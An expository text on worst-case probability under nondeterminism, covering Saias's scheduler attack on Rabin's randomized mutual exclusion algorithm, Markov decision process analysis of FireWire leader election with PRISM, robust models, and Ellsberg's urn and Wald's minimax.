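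The shared variable in that version has three parts: a flag for whether the resource is occupied, the highest lottery number in the current round, and a random round number from 0 to 99. A round runs from one entry into the critical section to the next. Each process also keeps its own lottery number and the round number under which it drew it. When a waiting process takes a step, it does one of three things:

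1. If the resource is free, its lottery number equals the highest and its round number matches, it enters. It sets the flag, resets the highest number to 0 and picks a new round number at random.
2. Otherwise, if its round number doesn't match, or its lottery number is above the recorded highest, it draws a new lottery number, updates the highest and copies the current round number.
3. Otherwise it waits for its next step.

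Lottery number 1 has probability 1/2, number 2 has probability 1/4, and so on up to a cap of log₂ n + 4. Rabin showed that among any m fresh draws, with m up to n, the highest number appears exactly once with probability at least 2/3. With two draws, the probability of a tie is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3, if we ignore the cap. All m processes draw in the same way, so each should have an equal share of that 2/3. Rabin claimed that a process competing with m − 1 others enters with probability at least c/m, where c is about 2/3. With ten processes competing, that is about 0.067. Lynch and Saias (1991) restate the claim and stress that it was supposed to hold for every adversary.

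The adversary is the scheduler. It sees which process takes each step and when a process enters or leaves its critical section, but not the lottery numbers or the round number, so it seems to have no way to put a particular process at a disadvantage.

### A group that depends on the winner

Saias's *Proving Probabilistic Correctness Statements* refutes the claim with a schedule that works against process 1. While the resource is occupied, the scheduler gives process 1 one step, in which it draws a number. When the resource becomes free, the scheduler gives two steps each to processes 2 through n, in order, before returning to process 1. Two steps are enough for a process to draw a number and enter if that number is the highest. The round therefore ends with the first process whose number equals or exceeds process 1's.

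For every m from 2 to n − 1, a round has exactly m participants when process m wins, so process 1 loses all of these rounds. According to the claim, process 1 should win with probability at least 2/(3m) when m processes take part.

With three processes, and again ignoring the cap, the probabilities are:

| Participants | Probability | Process 1 wins, given this number | Claimed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
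| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 5/7 | 2/9 |

Process 1 wins about 24 per cent of rounds overall. The claimed minimums, weighted by how often each case occurs, would give it about 30 per cent.

Rabin's argument goes wrong at the words "given m participants". For a scheduler A, let W be the event that process 1 wins and I the event that m processes take part. Then

P_A(W | I) = P_A(W and I) / P_A(I).

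The scheduler influences both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. The symmetry argument relies on the fact that in a fixed group of m processes, each is equally likely to have the highest number. But in Saias's schedule, the group isn't fixed until the round ends, and its membership depends on the lottery numbers. Process 2 wins every round with two participants.

Saias concludes more generally that an adversary who minimises a conditional probability acts as if it knew the condition in advance. The scheduler doesn't know beforehand that a round will have two participants. But some possible schedule makes "two participants" coincide with "process 1 loses", and the worst case is taken over all schedules, including that one.

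This failure might seem to come from how the claim is worded more than from the algorithm. Saias found it "not too surprising". In the three-process example, process 1's overall chance of 0.24 is still above 2/9, so a weaker guarantee of c/n, based on the total number of processes, would hold under this schedule. He therefore tested the weaker guarantee too.

### What the scheduler can work out

It is easiest to see what went wrong in an algorithm by Ben-Or that Rabin described in the same paper. It works in the same way, except that lottery numbers and round numbers can only be 0 or 1. Its promised chance of entry was 1/(2en), or roughly 0.18/n. Saias gives a sequence of steps after which process 2 has no chance at all:

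- In the first round, the scheduler gives steps to processes 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and process 3 enters. Process 2 had two steps and didn't get in, so process 1 must have drawn 1 and process 2 must have drawn 0. Call the round number 0.
- In the second round, the order is 4, 1, 1, 5, 5, and process 5 enters. If the round number had stayed at 0, process 1 would have got in during its two steps. So the round number is now 1, and process 1 drew again and lost to process 4, which has a 1.
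- In the third round, processes 6, 4 and 4 take steps and nobody enters. By the same reasoning, the round number has gone back to 0 and process 6 has a 1.

Process 2 still has round number 0 and lottery number 0 from the first round. Its round number matches the current one, so it doesn't draw again. If the scheduler now lets it compete, it is certain to lose, because its 0 can't beat process 6's 1. The scheduler needed some luck to reach this position, but the weak promise was supposed to hold whatever had happened before.

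Rabin's own algorithm has more possible lottery numbers, so the scheduler can't deduce them exactly, but it can still make good guesses. The round number is meant to make processes discard their old lottery numbers. But a returning process has a 1 in 100 chance of matching the new round number by accident, and then it may keep its old lottery number. Saias's scheduler collects processes whose old lottery numbers are high.

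To find one, the scheduler waits until the resource is free, gives one step to some process j, and then gives two steps each to s other processes. If no process has entered, j must hold the highest number, and Saias calls it a survivor. With 1,024 processes and s = 512, a survivor's number is probably 9 or more, while a fresh draw has only a 1 in 256 chance of being that high. The scheduler then gives the survivor no more steps, apart from the rare step that fairness requires. Over many rounds, it sets aside half the processes this way. For each of the ten highest lottery numbers, it ends up with n/20 processes that each have some minimum chance of holding that number.

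Then comes the attack. While the resource is occupied, the scheduler gives one step to every process in the other half, including the victim. The highest lottery number is now almost certainly one of the top ten, with a probability of failure of about e⁻³², or 10⁻¹⁴. When the resource opens, the scheduler brings in the stored processes. If one of them happens to match both the round number and the highest lottery number, it enters at once, ahead of the victim. Saias shows that the victim's chance of entering is at most

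e⁻³² + cⁿ,

where c is a constant below 1.

The second term shrinks exponentially with n, while the probability Rabin promised shrinks only like 1/n. But c is so close to 1 that, with the constants in the proof, the bound falls below 2/(3n) only once n reaches about three million. Those constants allow a stored process about a 1 per cent chance of holding the required lottery number. So the proof shows that Rabin's claim doesn't hold for every n, but not that the attack would work on a system with fifty processes. This scheduler chooses its test processes at random, so a better one might need far fewer processes. Saias also shows that the scheduler can repeat the attack, using the rounds in between to collect new survivors. It can almost always shut out the same hundredth of the processes in every round where it lets them compete.

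A larger set of round numbers would make accidental matches rarer, but Saias shows that the attack still works for large n unless the set grows about as fast as n. The shared variable would then be about as large as an algorithm without randomness needs.

The scheduler can even learn something about the round number. Rabin argued that a process's old round number differs from the new one with probability 0.99, because the new one is random. That is correct before the round starts. But a process that lost the last round probably drew a low number, and if it loses again, this is some evidence that it kept that number, which it would do only if the round number had repeated. Saias describes a history after which the probability is below 0.99, though the effect is small. In that history, a process that drew a new number would lose one time in three, so even if a process with a matching round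 number were certain to lose, Bayes' rule would lower the probability only to about 0.97.

### The repair

Saias also proved, for a slightly simplified version of the code, that Rabin's bound of 2/(3m) holds under two conditions. Every participant must draw a fresh lottery number in each round, and the scheduler must give every participant a step before the resource becomes free, committing to the group in advance. If only the first condition holds, a process still has a chance of at least 0.1/n against any scheduler.

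The scheduler can influence whether process i wins, so the proof of the stronger result replaces that event with "process i has the single highest of m fresh numbers", which depends only on the random draws. Segala (1995), in *Modeling and Verification of Randomized Distributed Real-Time Systems*, generalized this kind of step into what he called coin lemmas. A coin lemma gives a lower bound on the probability that certain random draws come out a certain way, whatever the scheduler does.

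Kushilevitz and Rabin (1992), in *Randomized mutual exclusion algorithms revisited*, accepted the criticism and changed the algorithm. According to Saias, the new version holds the competition for a round before that round begins, so the scheduler cannot adjust the group while the winner is being decided. It also resets each process's stored numbers to 0. The size of the shared variable grows with (log₂ n)², which is about 400 for a million processes. Kushilevitz and Rabin report recovering essentially the same results as in 1982.

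### Classes of adversary

The coin examples separate three broad classes of adversary. The table shows the worst-case probability for each one:

| Adversary | Set y, then toss x: x = y | Toss x, then set y: x = y | Pick a coin, then toss it: heads | Toss two coins, then pick one: heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed in advance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| sees the past | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| sees everything | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

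Computer scientists often call an adversary in the first row oblivious or static, and one in the second row adaptive. The 3/4 in the last row of the third example depends on each coin having its own source of random bits. Rand and Zdancewic note that if one source supplies both coins, even an adversary who knows the future gains nothing from choosing between two identical commands.

Rabin's scheduler lies between the first two rows because it sees only part of the past, as many realistic adversaries do. Segala's framework allows for such adversaries by restricting the permitted resolutions, for example to oblivious schedulers or to fair ones, which never ignore a waiting process forever.

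An adversary who knows the whole past gains nothing by tossing a coin between two moves because, as with the switch, the toss only averages their failure probabilities. If we start from the last decision and work backwards, replacing each toss with whichever move makes failure more likely, the resulting adversary uses no randomness and does at least as well. Randomizing doesn't help with a conditional probability like Rabin's either, because a mixture of schedules gives a value between the lowest and highest values for the individual schedules, excluding any under which the condition never occurs.

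Tossing coins can help an adversary that doesn't remember its past choices. Suppose it must set two bits to different values but can't remember whether it has already set one. Without a coin, it makes the same choice both times and always fails, but if it tosses a fresh coin for each bit, it succeeds half the time. Full knowledge of the past removes this advantage, because the adversary can then tell which bit it is setting and choose accordingly.

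### Which adversary fits the question

In *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, Halpern and Tuttle (1993) use betting to analyze the choice of adversary. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin and covered it. Is the probability of heads 1/2, or is it already 0 or 1, although we don't know which? Their answer depends on who offers us a bet on heads. If the other person hasn't seen the coin either, an even-money bet breaks even on average, and 1/2 is the right figure. Somebody who has looked can offer us the bet only when the coin shows tails, and we would then lose at any odds.

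Halpern and Tuttle distinguish this betting opponent from the adversary who settles the nondeterministic choices. They add a third adversary, who decides when the bet takes place, which matters in systems whose processes share no clock. Suppose a fair coin is tossed up to ten times and we bet on the most recent toss. If the adversary watches the coin and stops for the bet as soon as it lands heads, the toss we bet on is heads with probability 1023/1024.

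Rabin's claim can be read as a bet that a process makes when it starts to compete, against an opponent who knows what the scheduler has seen so far. Saias defines the weaker promise this way, by conditioning on the visible history up to the end of the previous round. Conditioning on the full history would in effect show the scheduler the lottery numbers, and he remarks that lockout is then easy. Conditioning on m is a mistake because it uses information from after the bet, when nobody yet knows m.

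An adversary with more information has more resolutions available, so the worst-case probability of failure is the same or higher. A bound proved against a well-informed adversary therefore also holds against a less informed one, but it may be too high to be useful. For example, an engineer who assumes the scheduler can read the lottery numbers will get no useful guarantee from Rabin's algorithm, even if the real scheduler gives processes turns in a fixed order.

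Assuming the scheduler sees too little is more dangerous than assuming it sees too much, because the resulting bound can be false. *Randomized protocols for asynchronous consensus* describes very simple protocols that assume the scheduler behaves randomly, but this assumption may not hold in practice. Rabin was more careful and gave the scheduler a reasonable list of things to observe, but he underestimated what it could infer from them. A worst-case probability has to cover every scheduling rule that uses the permitted observations, including rules that depend on which process lost three rounds ago.

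Sometimes the designer doesn't have to decide what the scheduler knows. *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* contrasts Rabin's algorithm with randomised algorithms that work even against a very well-informed scheduler. Some of these work when the scheduler knows the results of future random draws. For two processes, variables with four possible values are enough.

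## FireWire leader election: computing the worst case and designing against it

Saias had to invent the schedule that defeats Rabin's lottery. When a system has finitely many states and the adversary can see its current state, a computer can find the worst resolution by routine calculation on a Markov decision process.

*Markov decision processes* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the VTSA Summer School, describes a Markov decision process as having a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has at least one choice of probability distribution over the next state.

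### A machine with two decisions

Suppose a machine starts a job in the state "running" and may slip into the state "degraded". Each state offers two choices:

| State | Choice | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| running | A | fails with probability 0.01, otherwise ends safely |
| running | B | becomes degraded with probability 0.1, otherwise ends safely |
| degraded | C | fails with probability 0.05, otherwise ends safely |
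| degraded | D | fails with probability 0.2, otherwise returns to running |

Write x for the worst-case probability that a running machine eventually fails, and y for the same probability when the machine is degraded. The adversary takes the larger option in each state, so

x = max(0.01, 0.1y),

y = max(0.05, 0.2 + 0.8x).

The term 0.2 + 0.8x is for choice D, where the machine either fails at once or returns to running and again has probability x of failing. This term is at least 0.2, so the adversary prefers D to C. That makes 0.1y at least 0.02, so the adversary also prefers B to A. Substituting gives x = 0.02 + 0.08x, so x = 0.02/0.92, or about 0.0217, and y is about 0.217.

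Replacing "max" with "min" gives the best case. In the degraded state, C has the lowest failure probability, 0.05, and B followed by C fails with probability 0.005. B therefore belongs to both the worst resolution and the best one. An engineer who looked only one step ahead would call A the dangerous choice, because B can't cause an immediate failure.

An adversary may use the whole history, but it doesn't need to here. For the probability of eventually reaching a given set of states, some worst-case adversary always makes the same choice in the same state, a result that VTSA Summer School's slides describe as crucial. Such an adversary is called memoryless, and the machine has four of them. The two that pick A give 0.01, B with C gives 0.005, and B with D gives 0.0217. We can compare four by hand, but a system with 30 two-choice states has more than a billion.

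### Value iteration

Value iteration avoids the comparison. It starts with a guess of 0 for both unknowns and puts the guesses into the right-hand sides of the equations to get better ones:

| Round | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.0208 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.0216 | 0.21664 |
| 5 | 0.021664 | 0.21728 |
| limit | 0.021739 | 0.217391 |

After n rounds, x is the worst-case probability that a running machine fails within n steps. The adversary's best choice is A with one step left and B with two or more. Under a time limit, the adversary's choice therefore has to depend on how much time remains, which matters for FireWire.

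The values approach the answer from below, so stopping too early gives a risk that is too low. PRISM is a program that computes worst-case and best-case probabilities for Markov decision processes. Its web page on the FireWire study, *IEEE 1394 FireWire Root Contention Protocol*, gives the study's code and results. The study stopped the computation when the relative change between rounds fell below one in a million, but a small change between rounds doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose a machine fails with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, ends safely with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise carries on. Its probability of eventually failing is 0.5, but the study's rule would end the computation at about 0.083.

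A separate check can give an upper bound. Substituting the guesses x = 0.022 and y = 0.218 into the right-hand sides gives 0.0218 and 0.2176, both below the guesses. Value iteration started at 0, also below the guesses, and larger inputs never give smaller outputs, so no later round can rise above 0.022 and 0.218. The true worst case is therefore at most 0.022, regardless of how the guesses were found.

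The check also leads to a second method, linear programming, which finds the smallest x and y that satisfy the four inequalities x ≥ 0.01, x ≥ 0.1y, y ≥ 0.05 and y ≥ 0.2 + 0.8x. A third method, policy iteration, improves an adversary step by step. If the adversary starts with A and C, the failure probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05. Choosing D in the degraded state would give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, so the method switches from C to D. B now gives 0.0208, which is more than A's 0.01, so the method switches to B. After that, no change makes failure more likely.

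The equations can have more than one solution. If the running machine also had a choice "wait" that left it running, the first equation would become x = max(0.01, 0.1y, x), and x = y = 1 would satisfy both equations. The worst-case probability is the smallest solution. Value iteration finds this solution because it starts from 0.

### What a simulation would report

Engineers often estimate a failure rate by running a model many times and counting the failures. A simulator has to settle the unresolved choices somehow, and the easiest way is to toss a fair coin for each. The equations then contain averages instead of maximums:

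x = ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.1y,

y = ½ × 0.05 + ½ × (0.2 + 0.8x).

The solution is x ≈ 0.0115, about half the worst case. A million simulation runs would put the estimate within about 0.0002 of this figure. The estimate falls short of the worst case because the coin is one particular resolution. More runs would bring the estimate closer to 0.0115, but they wouldn't show what a different resolution would do.

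The *Adversaries* page of PRISM's manual gives a command that exports an adversary attaining the maximum. For the machine, the exported rule would be "B when running, D when degraded", and a simulation that followed it would give 0.0217. An engineer can read the rule and ask whether anything in the real system could behave that way.

### Two devices and a coin

FireWire, or IEEE 1394, is a standard for connecting video and audio equipment. People can plug in or unplug devices at any time, and after each change the devices have to elect a leader to manage the connection. To do this, they send their neighbours the request "be my parent". Sometimes two devices send this request to each other at the same moment, and neither can become the leader. The standard calls this root contention.

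Each of the two devices then tosses an electronic coin to choose a fast or slow wait. A fast wait lasts between 760 and 850 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second), and a slow one between 1,590 and 1,670 ns. If the coins differ, the fast device sends its request first, and the slow device accepts it and becomes the leader. If the coins agree, the requests may cross again, in which case the devices start over.

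Unlike the coin, the delays have no distribution. The standard limits each wait to an interval without assigning probabilities inside it, and a signal can take any time up to a maximum to travel along the wire. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Deadline Properties*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Sproston therefore let an adversary choose the delays. They sought the minimum probability, over all adversaries, that the devices have a leader by a given deadline. One minus this minimum is the worst-case probability of missing the deadline.

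The analysis covers two wire lengths. The longer wire has a delay of 360 ns and is close to the longest with which the protocol still works correctly. The shorter wire is within the standard's distance limit, which gives a delay of at most 22.725 ns. This was rounded up to 30 ns so that the model could count time in units of 10 ns. Rounding up gives the adversary extra options, so the computed risk may be too high but not too low.

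Time in this model is continuous, so there are infinitely many states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that an adversary restricted to whole-number times reaches the same maximum and minimum, provided that every timing condition includes its endpoints and none compares two clocks, as is true for FireWire. For example, the adversary can choose the longest fast wait, exactly 850 ns, and fractions of a time unit would not improve on this.

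The deadline requires an extra clock that records the time since the start. Without it, the adversary couldn't determine the remaining time from the state. The clock makes the model much larger. For the long wire, the full model with two devices and two wires has 212,268 states without a deadline and 171,720,679 with a deadline of 10,000 ns. Computing the probability for that deadline took about 26 hours.

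Kwiatkowska and colleagues also built a smaller model that merges the devices and wires into one component with ten locations. For the same deadline it has 686,333 states, and the calculation took about a minute. Every adversary of the full model has a counterpart in the smaller one, but the smaller one may also have extra adversaries, so its minimum probability could have been lower than the full model's. The two minimums matched at every deadline for which the team ran both models.

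An adversary must also let time pass. If it could stop time, the devices would neither elect a leader nor miss the deadline. Kwiatkowska and colleagues exclude such adversaries and show that this doesn't change the worst-case probability, because for every adversary that stops time, another lets time run and makes a missed deadline at least as likely.

### The chance of missing a deadline

The table gives the published minimum probabilities and the risks that follow from them:

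| Deadline (ns) | Leader elected, 360 ns wire | Risk of missing | Leader elected, 30 ns wire | Risk of missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4,000 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.781 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.852 | 0.148 |
| 6,000 | 0.852 | 0.148 | 0.932 | 0.068 |
| 8,000 | 0.939 | 0.061 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

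(PRISM's web page labels one copy of the 30 ns figures "long wire". A reader who trusted the label would put the long-wire risk at 10,000 ns at 1 per cent instead of 2.5.)

A single simple adversary accounts for all these figures: it always uses the longest delays. With the long wire, the two tosses then take 360 ns, a fast wait takes 850 and a slow wait takes 1,670. A round in which both coins show "fast" lasts 1,210 ns, and any other round lasts 2,030. By 5,000 ns the devices can have a leader in four ways:

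- the coins differ in the first round, with probability 1/2, after 2,030 ns;
- two fasts, then different coins, with probability 1/8, after 3,240 ns;
- two slows, then different coins, with probability 1/8, after 4,060 ns;
- two fasts twice, then different coins, with probability 1/32, after 4,450 ns.

These add up to 0.78125, the published figure.

The sum also explains why the risk falls in jumps as the deadline grows. With the long wire, the worst-case chance of missing the deadline is 1 at 2,000 ns and 1/2 at 2,030 ns. An engineer with a 2,000 ns deadline might conclude that the protocol is useless, although allowing 30 ns more would halve the risk.

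If a simulation drew both the time taken by the tosses and the final wait uniformly from the ranges that the smaller model allows, only about 0.3 per cent of rounds in which the coins differ would last longer than 2,000 ns. A leader would therefore be elected within 2,000 ns in at least 49 per cent of simulated contentions, whereas the published minimum is 0.

The best-case probability of electing a leader by 2,000 ns is 1. Two devices with the same toss can still elect a leader if one device's request arrives before the other has finished waiting. In the smaller model, favorable delays produce a leader by 1,230 ns regardless of the coin tosses. The delays alone can therefore change the probability of electing a leader by the deadline from 0 to 1.

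If there is no deadline, the devices elect a leader with probability 1 under every adversary, because the coins differ with probability 1/2 in each round and no choice of delays can stop the devices from tossing again.

The stopping rule affects the figures for very long deadlines. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a success probability of 0.999996, which implies a risk of 4 in a million, at both 100,000 ns and 1,000,000 ns, but they warn that the agreement doesn't mean the calculation had converged. Daws, Kwiatkowska and Norman later found a risk of about 8 in a hundred million for the long wire at only 40,000 ns (*Automatic Verification of the IEEE-1394 Root Contention Protocol with KRONOS and PRISM*). A longer deadline can't raise the risk, so the earlier figure is at least about fifty times too high. The error is on the safe side because the earlier calculation approached the probability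 of success from below, whereas approaching the probability of failure from below would have understated the risk.

### Biasing the coin

The coins differ most often when they are fair, so a fair coin might seem the best design. Daws and colleagues tested a conjecture by Mariëlle Stoelinga that a coin slightly biased towards "fast" does better. These are the worst-case probabilities of missing the deadline with the long wire when both devices use the same coin:

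| Probability of "fast" | 3,000 ns | 4,000 ns | 6,000 ns | 10,000 ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.443 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.347 | 0.131 | 0.022 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.374 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.674 | 0.456 | 0.253 |

The conjecture holds for all these deadlines except the shortest. When both coins show "fast", the devices lose less time before the next toss, and up to a point this makes up for the higher chance of a tie. At 3,000 ns there is time for only one round in the worst case, so a quick second toss doesn't help and the fair coin is best.

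The column for 4,000 ns has a simple formula. Let p be the probability of "fast". The coins differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and both show "fast" with probability p². In the worst case, a leader emerges by 4,000 ns only if the coins differ in the first round, or if both show "fast" and then differ. A slow tie followed by different coins takes 4,060 ns and just misses. The risk is therefore

1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 + p²),

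which is lowest when p is about 0.61.

PRISM's web page on the biased coin lists results for different probabilities of "fast", in steps of 0.01. At 10,000 ns, the best probability for the long wire is 0.58, which lowers the risk from 0.0253 to 0.0219. For the short wire, the best probability is 0.61, which lowers the risk from 0.0100 to 0.0073, a reduction of more than a quarter. Bias reduces the risk by a larger proportion on the short wire because a fast tie takes about half as long as a slow one, compared with 60 per cent as long on the long wire.

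Two different coins would do even better. If one device always waited the short time and the other the long time, they would have a leader after one round. But Daws and colleagues point out that deciding beforehand which device gets which coin amounts to electing a leader. Every device has to follow the same procedure because nobody knows in advance which two will contend.

### Choosing a design against the worst case

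The choice of coin is an example of minimax. Write P_{d,r} for the probability under design d and resolution r. A designer who goes by the worst case looks for

minimum over designs d of the maximum over resolutions r of P_{d,r}(failure).

The maximum comes inside the minimum because the adversary responds to the finished design. In general, each candidate design needs its own worst-case calculation. FireWire is an easy case, because the longest delays reproduce the published figures whatever the bias of the coin. (Whether the worst case is the right thing to minimise is a question for Ellsberg's urn.)

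A designer may also control some of the choices made while the system runs. In the small machine, control over one state replaces "max" with "min" in that state's equation:

| Designer controls | Adversary controls | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| neither state | both states | 0.0217 |
| running (A or B) | degraded (C or D) | 0.01 |
| degraded (C or D) | running (A or B) | 0.01 |
| both states | neither state | 0.005 |

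A designer who controls only the running state picks A and accepts a failure probability of 0.01. B would give 0.005 if C followed it, but the adversary would choose D, raising the probability to at least 0.02. A designer who controls only the degraded state picks C, and the adversary's best choice is then A. Both kinds of control are equally valuable in this model, so an engineer could choose the cheaper one. A maintenance rule that forbids D would have the same effect as controlling the degraded state.

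A stochastic game is a model in which two opposing players share the choices and chance decides the rest. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013) use such games for safety in *A stochastic games framework for verification and control of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*. The systems they study combine continuous quantities, such as an aircraft's position, with discrete modes of operation. One player controls the system and tries to reach a target while staying out of an unsafe set, and the other player has the opposite aim. Ding and colleagues work backwards from the final step to compute the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee against the worst opponent. One of their applications is air traffic management.

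At most one player chooses in any state of the small machine, so neither has to guess the other's move. When both act at the same step, the worst-case probability depends on what the adversary sees, as it did with Rabin's scheduler. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues let the adversary see the controller's action before responding, so their guarantee also holds against an adversary that sees less.

### Probabilities known only within a range

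So far the adversary has controlled the choices but not the probabilities attached to them. Those probabilities are usually estimated from data, so they have a margin of error. Suppose D's failure probability lies between 0.15 and 0.25, which is roughly the 95 per cent confidence interval given by 50 failures in about 250 trials.

The adversary now also picks the probability q with which D fails. D leads to eventual failure with probability q + (1 − q)x, which increases with q, so the adversary picks 0.25. The equations become

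x = max(0.01, 0.1y),

y = max(0.05, 0.25 + 0.75x),

and the worst case is 0.025/0.925, or about 0.027. The uncertainty about D has raised the bound by almost a quarter. The best case remains 0.005, because the friendliest resolution never uses D. If the interval comes from a 95 per cent confidence calculation, the figure of 0.027 inherits that qualification, since the true q may lie outside the interval.

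A choice with several possible next states needs one more step, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the adversary can't set them all to their upper limits. It first gives each next state its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the state from which failure is most likely, until that state reaches its upper limit, and continues with the next most likely until none remains. Value iteration can repeat this step in every round.

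Models of this kind are called robust Markov decision processes. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for suitable sets of probabilities, solving them takes little more computation than solving ordinary Markov decision processes. The step-by-step method works if the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state regardless of its choices in other states, an assumption that Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, called "rectangularity".

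Rectangularity can make the bound too high. Suppose a job has two stages, which temperature affects in opposite ways. The first stage fails with probability q and the second with probability 0.4 − q, where q depends on the temperature and lies between 0.15 and 0.25. If the temperature stays the same throughout, the job fails with probability at most 0.3625. A rectangular model lets the adversary choose a different temperature for each stage, so each stage can fail with probability 0.25, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. The machine doesn't have this problem, because only D has an unknown probability and a higher value is always worse.

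### How much of the spread comes from unresolved choices

The gap between the best and worst cases shows how far the unresolved choices can move one probability. Piribauer's 2024 paper proposes a different measure, for a quantity X such as the time a network takes to process a message. It is based on half the expected squared difference between the values of X in two independent runs of the system. This is the ordinary variance if the same adversary controls both runs. Piribauer calls it the demonic variance if each run has its own adversary and both choose strategies that make the difference as large as possible.

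The demonic variance is always between one and two times the largest variance that a single adversary can produce. The non-determinism score is

(demonic variance − largest variance) / largest variance,

which lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that separate adversaries can't make two runs differ more, on average, than chance can under a single one.

Piribauer compares two designs for a communication protocol. In both, the expected processing time ranges from 1 to 3 depending on the unresolved choice, and the largest variance is 4. The demonic variance is 4 in the first design and 5 in the second, so their scores are 0 and 0.25. Piribauer prefers the first design because large differences in processing time between parts of a network require buffering and can lead to lost data.

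The score is less helpful for rare failures. Let X be 1 if the small machine fails and 0 if it doesn't. The adversaries make two runs most likely to differ in X by giving both the highest failure probability, 0.0217, so the demonic variance equals the largest ordinary variance and the score is 0. Yet the machine's unresolved choices can raise the probability of failure from 0.005 to 0.0217. In the smaller model of FireWire, with the long wire and a deadline of 2,000 ns, the score is 1 because one adversary can ensure that the devices have a leader in time and the other can prevent it.

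## Ellsberg's urn: worst-case probability as a guide to choice

Choosing FireWire's coin by its worst case assumes that a designer should minimise the worst case. The designer could instead assign probabilities to the possible delays and choose the coin with the lowest average risk. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that distinguishes between the two approaches. Many people's choices about the urn are consistent with judging each option by its worst case, but no single assignment of probabilities can explain them.

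### Four bets on one ball

The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random. Ellsberg offers a choice between a bet on red and a bet on black, each paying $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. He then offers a choice between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", for the same prize.

The unresolved variable is the number of black balls, b, which can be anything from 0 to 60. Each value of b gives every bet an ordinary probability of losing:

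| Bet | Probability of losing | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| black | 1 − b/90 | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| red or yellow | b/90 | 0 | 2/3 |

Someone who minimises the worst-case probability of losing picks red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Ellsberg reports that people very often made this pair of choices. A smaller group made the opposite choice both times.

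No single distribution explains either pattern. Preferring red to black means treating red as more probable than black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means treating black or yellow as more probable than red or yellow. Yellow is in both bets, so black must be more probable than red, which contradicts the first preference.

Ellsberg also rejects the explanation that these people think black and red are equally likely and simply break the ties in this way. He says that many people still prefer red to yellow after somebody removes one red ball, and that people are usually indifferent between black and yellow. To justify betting on red with only 29 red balls, they would have to expect at most 29 black balls and at most 29 yellow ones, but there are 60 black and yellow balls in total.

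The worst case has to be taken over the possible contents of the urn, while the draw stays random. Every bet can lose, so someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between the bets in both choices. Ellsberg rejected the simplest form of minimax for this reason.

The common choices also break an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that anyone whose choices obey all his axioms acts as if they had a single distribution. Under this axiom, the "sure-thing principle", a choice between two bets shouldn't depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. The two choices are otherwise identical, so someone who picks red in the first should pick "red or yellow" in the second.

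Ellsberg tried his examples on other theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms, but others violated them and, after thinking it over, wanted to keep doing so. Savage was in the second group when Ellsberg last tested him.

### Later experiments

Ellsberg reported conversations rather than a controlled experiment. Oechssler and Roomets (2015) surveyed 39 Ellsberg-type experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of subjects were ambiguity averse, meaning they preferred bets with known probabilities.

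The share of subjects who are ambiguity-averse depends heavily on the experiment's design. Charness, Karni and Levin (*Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, 2013) let subjects choose which event to bet on. A large majority were neutral between ambiguous and unambiguous bets, and only a few were averse. Letting people pick the colour may make them less suspicious that the experimenter has rigged the urn, which could explain part of the difference. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (*How Much Ambiguity Aversion*) used an urn with 10 red balls and 20 that were black or white, and looked for the point at which subjects became indifferent between a risky bet and an ambiguous one. They describe ambiguity aversion as only a secondary phenomenon.

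Most of these bets offer a prize, whereas an engineer is usually trying to avoid an unlikely loss. Fewer experiments have tested unlikely losses, and those also point to ambiguity aversion. But Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), found only limited evidence linking people's choices in the laboratory to their decisions elsewhere. Even if everyone chose by the worst case, that wouldn't show that they should.

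### Wald's minimax

The statistician Abraham Wald made the worst case into a general rule for decisions in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He assumed a fixed but unknown "state of nature", such as the number b of black balls, and a loss that depends on the decision and on chance. Wald's "risk" is the expected loss for a given state of nature. If a losing bet has a loss of 1 and a winning bet has a loss of 0, the risk of betting on black is 1 − b/90. Minimax, the same rule that picked FireWire's coin, selects the decision with the smallest maximum risk.

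Wald therefore uses the word "risk" differently from Benveniste and Raclet. In Wald's sense, the bet on black has 61 risks, one for each possible urn. Benveniste and Raclet's risk is a single number, the largest of these.

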